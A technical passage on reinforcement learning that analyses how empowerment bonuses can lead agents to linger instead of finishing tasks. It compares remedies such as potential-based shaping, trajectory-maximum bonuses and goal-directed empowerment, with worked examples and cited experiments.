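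The joint objective interferes less with finishing in the four-choice hub because it rewards only the control that the agent exercises. At β = 0.7 per bit, an agent with the state bonus never leaves. The joint objective's optimal policy enters the goal on 64% of steps and otherwise waits, so it usually finishes within a step or two. This holds only if the agent has nothing else to control. If the hub instead contains a dial with four settings, the agent can exercise 2 bits of control per step by turning it at random. It then enters the goal on only 1.6% of steps and takes about 62 steps on average to finish.

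### What the experiments show

Leibfried and colleagues suggested that the two signals partly conflict, but they didn't test this. Their main learning curves are poor evidence because they show the best average reward so far, which can't fall even if an agent learns to finish a task and then stops finishing it. They also published the raw curves, which can fall.

A planning experiment by Catenacci Volpi and Polani shows the failure. On a 12 × 12 grid, the shortest route to the goal runs through a narrow tunnel, and each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent arrives. The planner scores each neighbouring state by a four-step empowerment term plus μ times the state's task value, where a larger μ corresponds to a stricter minimum on task return. With μ = 0.03, the agent stops at the tunnel's entrance, and with μ = 0.04, it stops one cell in. With μ = 0.17, it reaches the goal from every cell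 on the grid.

Unlike the agent in the hub, this one can stop partway because the planner compares neighbouring states and doesn't add up empowerment over the whole future. It stops wherever the next step would lose more empowerment than it gains in weighted task value. Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret this as incomplete commitment to the goal, with the agent waiting where it could still serve another goal if one appeared. Waiting is sensible if the goal may move, but if the goal is fixed, the agent has failed the task.

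A smaller bonus can lengthen the route without preventing the agent from finishing. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020), which introduced LatentGCE, tested this with a ball that must pass from one half of a box to the other. A narrow tunnel leads almost straight to the goal, and a wider one lies farther away. The reward was 1 at the goal plus β times the current state's empowerment, with γ = 0.95. As β increased, the agent came to prefer the wide tunnel and took longer to arrive.

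The paper presents the detour as a gain in safety, but nothing in the environment was dangerous, since a ball that hit a wall just moved back to the wall's surface. The detour would be worthwhile if the narrow tunnel contained a hazard that the task reward left out.

Garg and colleagues warn that adding empowerment to the reward at each step can keep a policy from leaving highly empowered states. They instead base their bonus on the highest empowerment reached anywhere in a trajectory. They don't report how often a per-step bonus fails, but their empowerment estimates indicate that it would cause trouble in the soccer task. Empowerment rises as the four-legged robot approaches the ball, drops sharply when it kicks the ball away, and rises again as it catches up. A per-step bonus would therefore favour keeping the ball close over shooting at a distant target.

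The pattern is similar for a robot arm that has to move a cube. Estimated empowerment rises as the gripper approaches the cube and falls while the arm carries it, because the gripper has to stay closed to keep control. It rises again when the arm puts the cube down. The agent would therefore give up some of its bonus while carrying the cube, which the task requires.

### Building up empowerment and spending it

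Ji and colleagues, in *Scaling Empowered Agents* (October 2026), avoid this conflict by giving the two activities to separate policies. Every episode has two phases:

1. For the first 100 steps, one policy moves the agent towards states with high empowerment.
2. The program then picks a skill at random, and a second policy carries it out for up to 300 steps, or 900 in Crafter.

The skill policy learns skills that a classifier can tell apart. The first policy's reward at each state is the average estimated value of eight random skills started there.

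The first policy behaved much as expected from the hub example. The four-legged robot went to the middle of its arena and stayed there. In a test with three cubes in a corner, a robot arm moved behind the cubes, where it could easily reach them, and stayed there. The skills then sent the four-legged robot in different directions and made the arm knock the cubes apart.

Ji and colleagues describe the first policy as building up empowerment and the skills as using it up. In their traces, estimated empowerment rises in the first phase and falls after the switch, though each trace comes from a single training run with four skills. The broader results are better supported because they come from five training runs per environment, each tested in 128 randomized environments. In Crafter, the two phases together unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per episode, compared with about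 5.5 for the best earlier method without a task reward.

Training the two policies in separate episodes worked worse. The skill policy still learned useful skills from the usual starting position. But the empowerment-seeking policy often ended up far from the middle of the arena or the cubes, and the empowerment estimate needs examples of skills that start in the places that policy reaches.

These experiments show how strongly empowerment attracts an agent to a good starting position, but they don't show an agent failing at a task, because the agents had no task to finish. A timer ended the first phase, so the first policy never had to choose to give up its empowerment. A single policy with a task reward and an empowerment bonus has to make that choice itself, and it gets another bonus for each step it waits.

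### Recognizing the problem

The clearest symptom is that total return rises while the success rate falls. In the hub with β = 0.7 and γ = 0.9, an agent that enters the goal at once has a total return of 11.4 and a task return of 10. If it later discovers that it can wait, its task return drops to 0 but its total return rises to 14, so a plot of total return alone would show improvement.

Another symptom is that most episodes run to the time limit while the agent lingers in places with high empowerment. These may include a maze's corridor junctions and the area beside a ball, where Garg and colleagues' estimates peak. A map of how often the agent visits each place, shown beside the empowerment map, makes the lingering easy to see.

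An agent that has never found the goal will also linger, so these symptoms don't prove that the bonus is too large. A designer can tell the two causes apart by comparing the discounted combined return of a lingering episode with that of a successful one. The successful episode can come from a script, a person or an earlier version of the agent.

| β (per bit) | Return from finishing at once | Return from waiting forever | Why an agent might linger |
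|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.6 | 6 | It hasn't learned to finish |
| 0.7 | 11.4 | 14 | Waiting is the better policy under the combined reward |

In the first case, the agent needs better exploration or more training. In the second, the designer has to change the reward.

Exploration noise can hide the problem during training. A policy that enters the goal by accident on 2% of its steps will finish 98% of its 200-step episodes, but it will take an average of 50 steps to do what it could do in one. Recording the time to completion or testing the agent without the noise reveals the problem.

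*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic environments, includes one that a designer could adapt to check the code. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in the other, so it should stop. The designer can replace these rewards with the intended bonus and goal reward, then use the threshold formula to work out whether the agent should stay or stop. If the agent stays when β is well below the threshold, there is probably a mistake in the learning algorithm or in how the program handles the end of an episode.

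### Scoring the task without the bonus

The total return can rise as the agent gets worse at its task, so it can't be used to measure task performance. It also can't be used to compare agents with different values of β. An agent that waits in the hub gets a return of 14 when β is 0.7 and 28 when β is 1.4, though its behaviour is identical. Dai and colleagues therefore trained their robots on the combined reward but evaluated them on the task reward alone. Garg and colleagues report how often the agent reaches its goal.

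*Learning to Locomote* (2020) shows the value of this practice with a simpler bonus. The paper trained a simulated two-legged walker with a constant survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5 for each step it stayed upright, then tested every policy without the bonus. A bonus of 1 clearly worked best. Trained with no bonus, the walker struggled to find a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5 it exploited the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward. If the test had included the bonus, a walker that merely stayed upright could have outscored one that walked well.

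An empowerment estimate can't replace a task score either, because it can be high even when the agent has no real control. In Ji and colleagues' Crafter experiments, agents earned the most achievements, more than nine per episode, with a version of the reward whose values no longer estimated empowerment.

An empowerment bonus still affects the learned policy when the test score leaves it out. An agent that has learned to wait will still wait during the test, and its low task score accurately reflects that failure to finish. If the score recovers only after further training without the bonus, the bonus probably caused the waiting.

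A good task score can also be misleading if the bonus favours the same behaviour as the task. *DERAIL* makes this point about algorithms biased towards ending episodes early or late, which score well on tasks that reward the bias even if they have learned little else. Success at a balancing task is therefore weak evidence that the same combination of rewards will work when the agent has to reach a goal and stop.

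### Tasks where the two aims agree

Balancing tasks avoid the conflict because the upright position also has high empowerment. From there, gravity can help a pendulum, or a pole on a moving cart, reach many other states. Falling over ends the useful options as well as the task, so both the empowerment bonus and the task reward discourage it. In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, an agent with only an empowerment reward learned to swing the pole up and balance it about as quickly as one rewarded based on the pole's angle, with similar final performance.

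A small change to the task can bring the conflict back. In the same paper, a one-legged robot, the hopper, learned to stand upright using empowerment alone. That suits a balancing task, but the standard hopper task rewards moving forward, so standing still may earn a large empowerment bonus and little task reward. Some empowerment is still useful because a hopper that has fallen can't move forward. This may be why Leibfried and colleagues found that their bonus helped on this task.

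Empowerment and the task reward can also agree for only part of a task. In the taxi problem, *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* found that the states where empowerment stands out are exactly the subgoals of the delivery. But in the standard version, dropping the passenger off at the destination ends the episode. The three-step empowerment values in the paper's maps range from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, so a taxi in any of those states would give up an empowerment bonus of at least 1.55β per step by completing the delivery.

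## Bonuses that do not pay the agent to stay

The agent in the hub stays because it collects the same bonus again at every step. Two remedies still base the bonus on empowerment but calculate it differently. Potential-based shaping gives a bonus for changes in empowerment, so the agent gains nothing by staying put. The trajectory-maximum bonus depends only on the highest-empowerment state the agent reaches in an episode, so the agent keeps the bonus after leaving that state.

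### Rewarding changes in empowerment

Potential-based shaping comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, and adds this to the task reward at every step:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

With Φ = βE, the agent receives a reward when its empowerment rises enough and a penalty when it falls. On the map with the room and the corridor, with γ = 0.9, stepping from the corridor into the room gives a reward of 0.51β, and stepping back gives −0.90β. Waiting in the room gives −0.23β, because the potential after the step is discounted and the potential before it is not.

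The agent can't profit by going back and forth. A trip from the room to the corridor and back costs 0.44β in total after discounting, exactly as much as waiting in the room for two steps. This follows from adding up the shaping rewards along any path:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every state between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, so the two terms cancel and the sum telescopes. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as long as Φ is bounded. In a task that ends, it is zero if the terminal state has a potential of zero. Either way, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the agent can't change.

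The same sum, started from any state $s$ and action $a$, gives

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best.

The potential is 2β in the hub and zero at the goal. Each step of waiting in the hub gives −0.2β, for a discounted total of −2β if the agent never leaves. Entering the goal gives 10 − 2β.

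| Behaviour in the hub (γ = 0.9) | Return with a bonus of βE per step | Return with shaping, Φ = βE |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the goal at once | 10 + 2β | 10 − 2β |
| Wait five steps, then enter | 5.9 + 9.4β | 5.9 − 2β |
| Never enter | 20β | −2β |

With shaping, entering at once beats staying forever by 10 for every value of β, so the threshold of 0.56 disappears.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other reward for transitions, apart from a rescaling of the task reward, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. A designer therefore has to know something about the environment to use a different kind of bonus safely.

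The proof does not depend on Φ measuring empowerment, so a badly estimated potential may slow learning but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is a considerable advantage over the per-step bonus, which can permanently attract the agent to a state whose empowerment is overestimated.

### Conditions on the potential

The potential has to be zero in every terminal state. Suppose a room has two exits that both end the episode. One leads to the goal, which is in a dead end, and gives a reward of 1, while the other leads to open ground and gives no reward. If the program computes one-step empowerment as if the agent could keep moving, it assigns 1 bit to the goal and 2.32 bits to the open ground. At γ = 0.9, the exit to open ground becomes the better choice once β exceeds about 0.84 per bit. Setting both potentials to zero prevents this.

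Time limits need similar care. If an episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ rewards the agent for ending in a well-connected place. Setting the potential to zero at the final step prevents this, as Grześ showed in 2017. (If the learning algorithm treats the time limit as a mere interruption and estimates the value of continuing, the potential should stay as it is.)

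A potential that changes during training adds a further condition, which Devlin and Kudenko worked out in 2012. The telescoping sum needs each state to have the same potential when the agent arrives as when it leaves a moment later. The shaping reward is therefore

$$F_t=\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-\Phi_t(s_t),$$

where $\Phi_t$ is the version of the potential in use at step $t$.

A replay buffer can easily break this rule. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes recomputing both potentials with the current estimator from recomputing only the arrival state's. Suppose β = 0.01, γ = 0.99, and the estimate for every state has risen from 2 to 3 nats since the agent stored a transition. Recomputing both potentials gives a shaping reward of 0.01 × (0.99 × 3 − 3) = −0.0003. Recomputing only the arrival state's gives 0.01 × (0.99 ×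 3 − 2) = 0.0097, though the agent's empowerment hasn't changed. If the agent learned from a reward of 0.0097 at every step, the discounted sum would be 0.97, nearly as much as a goal reward of 1.

Even with both potentials recomputed, the agent faces a new shaped problem each time the estimator changes. The optimal policy stays the same, but the agent's value estimates must adjust each time the potential changes. Bahrpeyma also cautions that the guarantee for changing potentials doesn't automatically hold when the potential depends on the learner's own networks. Freezing the estimator before the task begins avoids both difficulties.

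### Why the guidance can be weak

Preserving the optimal policy doesn't mean the agent will find it sooner. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with a table of action values makes the same updates whether it receives shaping rewards or starts with the potential as its initial values. For many ways of choosing actions, it also behaves identically in both cases. Shaping with Φ = βE is therefore like starting the agent with the estimate that a state is worth βE and letting experience correct it.

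The guidance helps if empowerment resembles task value, but on the corridor map it steers the agent away from the goal. The agent receives a penalty of 0.90β when it first leaves the room for the corridor, compared with 0.23β for waiting. Until it has found the goal, it has no reason to expect that leaving will make up for the larger penalty. Shaping guarantees that the agent will prefer the goal once its value estimates are accurate, but that may take a long time if it rarely enters the corridor.

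The shaping reward can also mislead the agent by being negative when empowerment rises. Suppose an agent on a grid moves from a cell where it can reach 12 end points in two steps to one where it can reach 13. Its empowerment rises from 3.58 to 3.70 bits, but with γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the shaping reward is 0.9 × 3.70 − 3.58 = −0.25. At this γ, the shaping reward is positive only if empowerment rises by more than about 11%.

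Subtracting a constant from the potential can fix this. With Φ = β(E − 3) in non-terminal states, the same move earns about +0.05. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) derives how such a shift makes shaping more effective and tests it in gridworlds, Cart Pole and Mountain Car. The shift helps because an agent compares the rewards it has seen with its initial estimates for actions it hasn't tried. If those estimates are zero, a good move with a negative reward looks worse than an untried one.

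### Extensions to other intrinsic rewards

Many intrinsic rewards depend on the agent's whole history, so they have no obvious potential. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and Villalobos-Arias, 2024) proposed a conversion called PBIM that doesn't need one. PBIM gives the agent its intrinsic rewards as usual, then subtracts them all at the last step of the episode, adjusting for discounting. Later that year, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) extended this to "generalized reward matching" (GRM), which can subtract each reward earlier, for example ten steps after the agent receives it.

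They tested both in DoorKey, a small gridworld where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The intrinsic reward was a count bonus, which shrinks each time the agent revisits a place within an episode. The original bonus can make the agent delay reaching the goal, for the same reason as in the hub. The versions below also subtracted the intrinsic reward's running average from it before it was taken back.

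| Agent (γ = 0.995, bonus weight 0.02) | Training steps to converge | Steps per episode at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Did not converge | 634.8 |
| Count bonus | 2.88 million | 60.5 |
| Repaid at the end of the episode (PBIM) | 1.67 million | 51.8 |
| Repaid after ten steps (GRM) | 1.50 million | 37.1 |
| Repaid after one step (GRM) | 2.62 million | 36.3 |

GRM shortened the average episode by almost 40% compared with the plain count bonus. But each row seems to come from a single training run with 16 parallel copies of the environment, so some of the differences may be due to luck. For instance, the one-step version without the average subtracted failed completely at a weight of 0.02 but reached the goal in 35.7 steps at 0.025.

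The one-step version is the closest to shaping with empowerment. If the intrinsic reward is the next state's bonus, βE(s′), subtracting that bonus divided by γ one step later gives the shaping reward for Φ = (β/γ)E, apart from a constant at the start. No published experiment appears to use empowerment as the potential.

Forbes and colleagues exclude most empowerment bonuses from their guarantee, which requires that an intrinsic reward not depend on the agent's later actions. This exclusion is broader than it needs to be, because it should apply only to bonuses computed from the actions the agent goes on to take. $E(s)$ is a maximum over everything the agent could do from $s$, so it depends only on the state once the estimator is fixed, and Ng and colleagues' original theorem covers it.

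These methods can work poorly on harder tasks. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested PBIM and GRM on *Montezuma's Revenge* with random network distillation (RND), a curiosity bonus for states where a trained network fails to predict the output of a fixed random one. With PBIM, the agent never earned any task reward. GRM did best when it cancelled each bonus after one step, but still did significantly worse than unmodified RND.

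Discounting explains PBIM's failure. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a reward from 1,000 steps ago takes a penalty about 23,000 times as large. An agent that collected only 0.02 per step over those 1,000 steps would face a final penalty of about 46,000. Shaping with Φ = βE avoids such penalties because it rewards or penalizes each change in empowerment as it happens. The GRM result is a more serious concern for this kind of shaping, since the one-step version cancels its rewards almost as quickly and still lost much of the benefit of RND.

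Forbes and colleagues' alternative, ADOPS, changes the intrinsic reward only when that reward would reverse the agent's task-based preference. In the hub with β = 0.7, if the agent's current policy is to enter the goal at once, its combined return is 11.4. Waiting one step before entering lowers the task return from 10 to 9 but raises the combined return to 11.66. ADOPS would therefore reduce the bonus for waiting from 1.4 to just under 1.14, so that entering at once again has the higher combined return.

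ADOPS relies on the agent's own estimates of task value, which are poor early in training, so one variant phases the correction in gradually. This variant outperformed plain RND in *Montezuma's Revenge* over 20 runs each (p = 0.038). The evidence is modest because Forbes and colleagues tried three variants. They didn't test ADOPS with empowerment.

### Rewarding a new record

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) keep shaping useful in another way, by basing the potential on what the agent has achieved so far in training. They tested this in Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until the car reaches the flag.

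Rewarding the car's distance from the bottom at every step taught it to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus. Using the distance as an ordinary potential removed this incentive but didn't help the car learn. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that this may be because the car lost the reward it had gained every time it rolled downhill, which it must do to gain speed. When they used the greatest distance so far as the potential, with some smoothing, rolling back no longer reduced the potential, and the car learned to reach the flag sooner.

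Empowerment would raise much the same difficulty in robot soccer, where the robot has to give up empowerment when it kicks the ball away. Ordinary shaping would penalize the kick, but a potential based on the highest empowerment reached so far would not.

Lidayan and colleagues proved that a potential of this kind eventually preserves near-optimal behaviour if it never falls during training and has an upper limit. The amount by which it can still rise then shrinks until it is too small to matter. Skill-based estimates of empowerment have an upper limit, but Donsker–Varadhan estimates do not. One large overestimate could also set a maximum that the agent never exceeds, so the bonus would stop guiding the agent too early. Lidayan and colleagues include empowerment in their classification of intrinsic rewards but don't test it.

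### Learning empowerment from recordings

Garg and colleagues also use a maximum, but take it over a single trajectory. Their method first trains an estimator only on recorded transitions $(s,a,s')$, before the agent acts in the environment.

The estimator uses 50 skills. Each skill $z$ is a policy $\pi(a|s,z)$, and its occupancy measure $p^z(s^+|s)$ gives the probability that an agent following the skill from $s$ will be in state $s^+$ at a random later time. The probability of picking a given time is multiplied by γ = 0.99 with each further step. Empowerment is the mutual information between the choice of skill and the future state, maximized over possible skills.

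Nobody has carried out these skills, so the recordings contain no examples of where they lead. Garg and colleagues solve this problem in three parts:

1. **Occupancy models.** A neural network learns $p^z(s^+|s,a)$ in the same way that a value function learns future reward, from the recursion

$$p^z(s^+|s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}[s^+=s]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[p^z(s^+|s')\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[s^+=s]$ is 1 if the agent is in the target state and 0 otherwise. Each recorded transition supplies one step, and the network's predictions supply the rest. Targets $s^+$ are sampled at random from the recordings and almost never match the current state, so a second training loss uses the current state as the target.

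2. **Policy update.** For one skill at a time, the method works out how a different action in $s$ would change that skill's future states, and how this would change the mutual information. It then adjusts the skill to make its future easier to tell apart from the others'. A penalty keeps the skills near the recorded actions, because the occupancy models are unreliable for actions that the recordings don't cover.

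3. **Readout.** The finished models give the estimate

$$\hat E(s)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{z}\mathbb{E}_{s^+\sim p^z(\cdot|s)}\left[\log\frac{p^z(s^+|s)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{z'}p^{z'}(s^+|s)}\right].$$

If all the skills lead to the same future, every ratio is 1 and the estimate is zero. If two skills lead to futures that never overlap, the estimate for those two is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

The networks represent each future state as a point in a 256-dimensional space, where each skill's occupancy is a bell curve. This makes the last step practical because the program can draw samples from the curve instead of generating realistic states. The first two parts train together for a million steps.

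A little random noise in the skills' actions keeps almost identical paths from counting as distinct. In the ant maze, the estimate hardly changed when Garg and colleagues varied the noise level a thousandfold.

In a maze with teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, the estimate drops sharply at each entrance. This is correct because the agent can end up in many places from there but can't choose among them.

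### A bonus for the best state on a trajectory

Garg and colleagues then freeze the estimator and train a second network, $B(s,a)$, as the agent works on its task. For every transition on a completed trajectory, the network learns to predict the highest empowerment anywhere on that trajectory:

$$\min_B\;\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(B(s_t,a_t)-\max_{0\le k\le T}\hat E(s_k)\Big)^2\right].$$

The maximum covers states both before and after the transition, so an action gets a high score whether it enters or leaves a well-connected state. In the hub, every trajectory includes a state with 2 bits of empowerment. Waiting and entering the goal both have $B=2$, so the bonus doesn't affect the choice between them.

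The agent's policy maximizes

$$f(s,a,g)+\beta B(s,a)-\alpha_{\text{ent}}\log\pi(a|s,g),$$

on average over its actions. Here $f$ is a critic that scores how likely action $a$ is to lead to goal $g$, and the last term is an ordinary entropy bonus with weight $\alpha_{\text{ent}}$. The critic comes from contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains it to distinguish states that followed an action from states that didn't.

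$B$ enters the policy's objective directly. If a designer instead added $\beta B$ to the reward at every step, the agent would receive $2\beta$ for each step in the hub and have the same reason to stay as before.

Unlike shaping, the maximum bonus does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that one-time milestone bonuses in general avoid rewarding the agent repeatedly but can still change which trajectories it prefers. Suppose a two-step route to a goal reward of 1 runs through a corridor where empowerment is at most 1.58 bits, and a four-step route passes through a room where it reaches 2.32 bits. At γ = 0.9, the short route has a task value of 0.90 and the long one 0.73. If the agent chooses by task value plus β times the highest empowerment on the route, it takes the long route once β exceeds about 0.23 per bit. With shaping,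 it would prefer the short route at every β.

Much longer detours could be worthwhile with the weights in Garg and colleagues' experiments. An exact contrastive critic's score is the logarithm of the discounted chance of being at the goal, plus a constant, so each extra step lowers it by only about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. With β = 10, a route whose best state has 0.1 nats more empowerment would gain 1 point, enough to offset a detour of about 100 steps. A trained critic is less precise, but the comparison shows why it helps that Garg and colleagues reduce β to zero by the middle of training.

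Because the maximum includes the past, $B$ can also reward an action for something it didn't cause. Suppose that in the recordings, one action occurs in a dead end only on trajectories that came from a busy junction, and another occurs there only on trajectories that started in the dead end. The first action gets a higher score, even if both have the same effect.

### Results on goal-reaching tasks

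Garg and colleagues tested the bonus on four tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for learning to reach goals from recorded data. The agent starts each episode in a fixed position, receives one of several goals, and gets no reward until it reaches that goal. They paired the tasks with recordings of different quality, which gave nine combinations, and ran each agent with five random seeds. All agents, including those without a bonus, drew half of each training batch from the recordings.

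| Task | Goals | Recordings | β | Effect of adding the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 25 | Long, purposeful paths | 30 | Better |
| | | Short segments | 10 | Better |
| | | Random wandering | 10 | About the same |
| Point in a maze with teleporters | 41 | Long, purposeful paths | 30 | About the same |
| | | Short segments | 10 | Better |
| Four-legged robot pushing a ball | 8 | Long, purposeful paths | 10 | About the same |
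| | | Short segments | 10 | About the same |
| Robot arm moving a cube | 30 | Purposeful movements | 10 | Better |
| | | Very noisy movements | 30 | Better |

On the five combinations marked "better", the agent learned faster and reached a higher success rate than with contrastive reinforcement learning alone. Garg and colleagues plot the success rates without listing the values, so the exact gains are hard to state.

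The bonus may not have improved performance in soccer because it does little to help the robot choose which way to push the ball. Estimated empowerment peaks at the ball, so the bonus can guide the robot there. But once the robot has touched the ball, nearly every continuation has the same maximum estimated empowerment, so the robot has to rely on the critic for the hard part of the task.

The bonus also worked alongside other exploration methods. Adding it to RND improved on RND alone in the robot maze, the teleporter maze and the cube task. Both agents in that comparison were rewarded for novelty, so the gains suggest that empowerment provides information that novelty doesn't. Garg and colleagues also added the bonus to SUPE, which learns short skills from the recordings and then trains a policy to choose a new skill every few steps. This sped up learning in the robot maze and the cube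 task.

These results use the best of three weights for each combination, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are. If β had no effect, the best of three equally noisy results would still exceed the average by about 0.85 standard errors, almost the width of the error bands on the curves. Using the best weight also weakens the claim that the bonus does no harm on the other four combinations, because a poorly chosen weight might do harm.

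In the cube task with purposeful recordings, raising β from 10 to 30 made performance worse. So a bonus that doesn't reward the agent for waiting can still interfere with the task if it is too large.

### Choosing between the remedies

Shaping is the safer choice when the agent will keep its bonus throughout training, or when the designer doesn't trust the empowerment estimate. It needs no threshold for β, though a very large β can still slow learning. But the agent loses reward it earned earlier whenever the task requires it to give up empowerment, as when the robot kicks the ball or the arm lifts the cube.

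The maximum bonus doesn't penalize the agent for these moves, and experiments with empowerment itself support it. But its effect on the final policy depends on β and on when the designer removes it. Garg and colleagues didn't compare it with a per-step bonus or with shaping, so their experiments don't show how much taking the maximum helps.

Their frozen estimator would make that comparison fairly easy. It is a fixed function of the state, so $\beta\hat E$ meets the conditions for a potential once the designer sets it to zero in terminal states. The same estimate could supply all three bonuses to an agent that learns from ordinary rewards, on tasks such as the cube where finishing requires temporarily losing empowerment.

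## Maximizing empowerment subject to a minimum task return

Shaping and the trajectory-maximum bonus change how the agent earns its bonus. A designer can instead leave empowerment as it is and state how much task performance the agent has to keep. Catenacci Volpi and Polani took this route in 2020 with goal-directed empowerment, the highest empowerment attainable using only action distributions whose expected task value meets a set minimum:

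$$\bar E_h(s)=\max_{p(a^h|s)} I(A^h;S_{t+h}\mid S_t=s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{a^h}p(a^h|s)\,Q(s,a^h)\ge\bar Q_s.$$

Here $Q(s,a^h)$ is the expected task return if the agent carries out the sequence $a^h$ and then acts optimally for the task, and $\bar Q_s$ is the minimum average return over sequences in state $s$. Because the minimum applies to the average, the agent can still use a sequence with a low return if its probability is low enough.

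### Four actions

Suppose four actions lead to four different states and have task values of 10, 9, 9 and 0. Without a minimum task return, empowerment is highest when all four actions are equally likely, which gives 2 bits of empowerment and a mean task value of 7.

Now suppose the designer requires a mean of 9. When every action has its own outcome, the best distribution makes each probability proportional to $e^{\mu Q}$, where μ is a number that controls how strongly the distribution favours valuable actions. With $x=e^{-\mu}$, the weights relative to the best action are 1, $x$, $x$ and $x^{10}$. The mean has to fall short of 10 by exactly 1:

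$$\frac{2x+10x^{10}}{1+2x+x^{10}}=1.$$

This simplifies to $9x^{10}=1$, so μ = (ln 9)/10 ≈ 0.22. Other values of μ give the rest of the trade-off.

| μ | Probabilities | Mean task value | Goal-directed empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250, 0.250, 0.250, 0.250 | 7 | 2.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.315, 0.285, 0.285, 0.116 | 8.27 | 1.92 |
| 0.22 | 0.368, 0.296, 0.296, 0.041 | 9 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212, 0.00003 | 9.58 | 1.41 |
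| ∞ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 0 |

Giving up the first unit of task value gains 1.76 bits of empowerment, and giving up two more gains only another 0.24. Accepting slightly less than the optimal task value can therefore preserve most of the agent's empowerment, provided that some alternatives are nearly as good as the best action.

Ruling out the worst action and choosing equally among the other three gives 1.58 bits at a mean of 9.33. The constrained optimum at that mean gives slightly more, 1.62 bits, because it still assigns the worst action a probability of about 1%.

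### The modified Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

When several sequences lead to the same place, or outcomes are random, the answer needs a version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Catenacci Volpi and Polani derive it by adding the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\mu_s\ge0$:

$$I(A^h;S_{t+h}\mid s)+\mu_s\Big(\sum_{a^h}p(a^h|s)\,Q(s,a^h)-\bar Q_s\Big).$$

The ordinary algorithm gives each sequence a score $d(a^h)$ for how distinctive its outcomes are. At the maximum, $d(a^h)+\mu_sQ(s,a^h)$ is the same for every sequence with positive probability. In the example with a minimum of 9, this sum is 3.20 nats for all four actions. The worst action has zero task value, so its sum comes entirely from $d$, which is high because the action is rare and its outcome is therefore very informative.

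The computation has these steps:

1. Solve the task by ordinary value iteration to get the optimal action values.
2. Work out $Q(s,a^h)$ for every $h$-step sequence, by adding the expected reward along the way to the value of acting optimally afterwards.
3. Start with equal probabilities and compute the scores $d(a^h)$.
4. Multiply each probability by $e^{d(a^h)+\mu_sQ(s,a^h)}$, rescale, and repeat from the scores until the average of $d$ settles. That average is the goal-directed empowerment for this $\mu_s$.
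5. Adjust $\mu_s$ until the mean task value equals the minimum.

If the ordinary empowerment distribution already meets the minimum, as it would for a minimum of 6 in the example, $\mu_s$ is zero and the constraint has no effect. If the minimum is higher than the best sequence's value, there is no solution.

The multiplier μ also measures how quickly empowerment falls as the minimum rises. With a minimum of 9, raising the minimum by 0.1 reduces empowerment by about 0.022 nats. A fixed bonus weight of β = 1/μ ≈ 4.55 per nat would produce the same probabilities in this state, but the designer would have to find that number by trial and error. The minimum is also easier to carry over to a rescaled task. If every task value doubles, the designer doubles the minimum and the algorithm halves μ automatically.

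Step 4 has the same form as the inner loop of Leibfried and colleagues' joint objective, except that $Q$ here contains only task reward and no future empowerment. The agent needs the optimal $Q$ before the algorithm can start, so this method can only help it choose among ways of doing a task it has already solved, not discover how to do the task.

### Why the threshold is local

A single minimum for all states would make little sense. If every step gives a reward of −1, a cell two steps from the goal has a value of about −2, and a cell 20 steps away has a value of about −20. A minimum of −10 would allow almost any behavior in the nearer cell and be impossible to meet in the farther one. Catenacci Volpi and Polani also reject a minimum on the average over all states, because it wouldn't determine how much each state may fall short.

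In their experiments, however, they use the same μ in every state and let it determine each state's minimum. They don't set the minimums directly because a rule such as "at most 1 below the optimum" would have effects that are hard to compare between states. Using the same μ everywhere fixes an exchange rate between information and task value, much as a bonus weight does.

Goal-directed empowerment alone also doesn't tell the agent where to go. It measures how many adequate options a state has, so an agent that simply climbed it would settle wherever such options are plentiful, whether or not that is the goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani's policy instead picks the action with the highest expected value of

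$$R+\mu\,\bar Q(s')+\bar E_h(s'),$$

where $\bar Q(s')$ is the mean task value under the distribution that the algorithm finds at the next state. They compute this in a single pass. When they tried to recompute the task values from the resulting policy and repeat until everything agreed, the procedure oscillated between solutions. The joint objective has a convergence proof, and this policy does not.

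### Meeting every minimum without finishing

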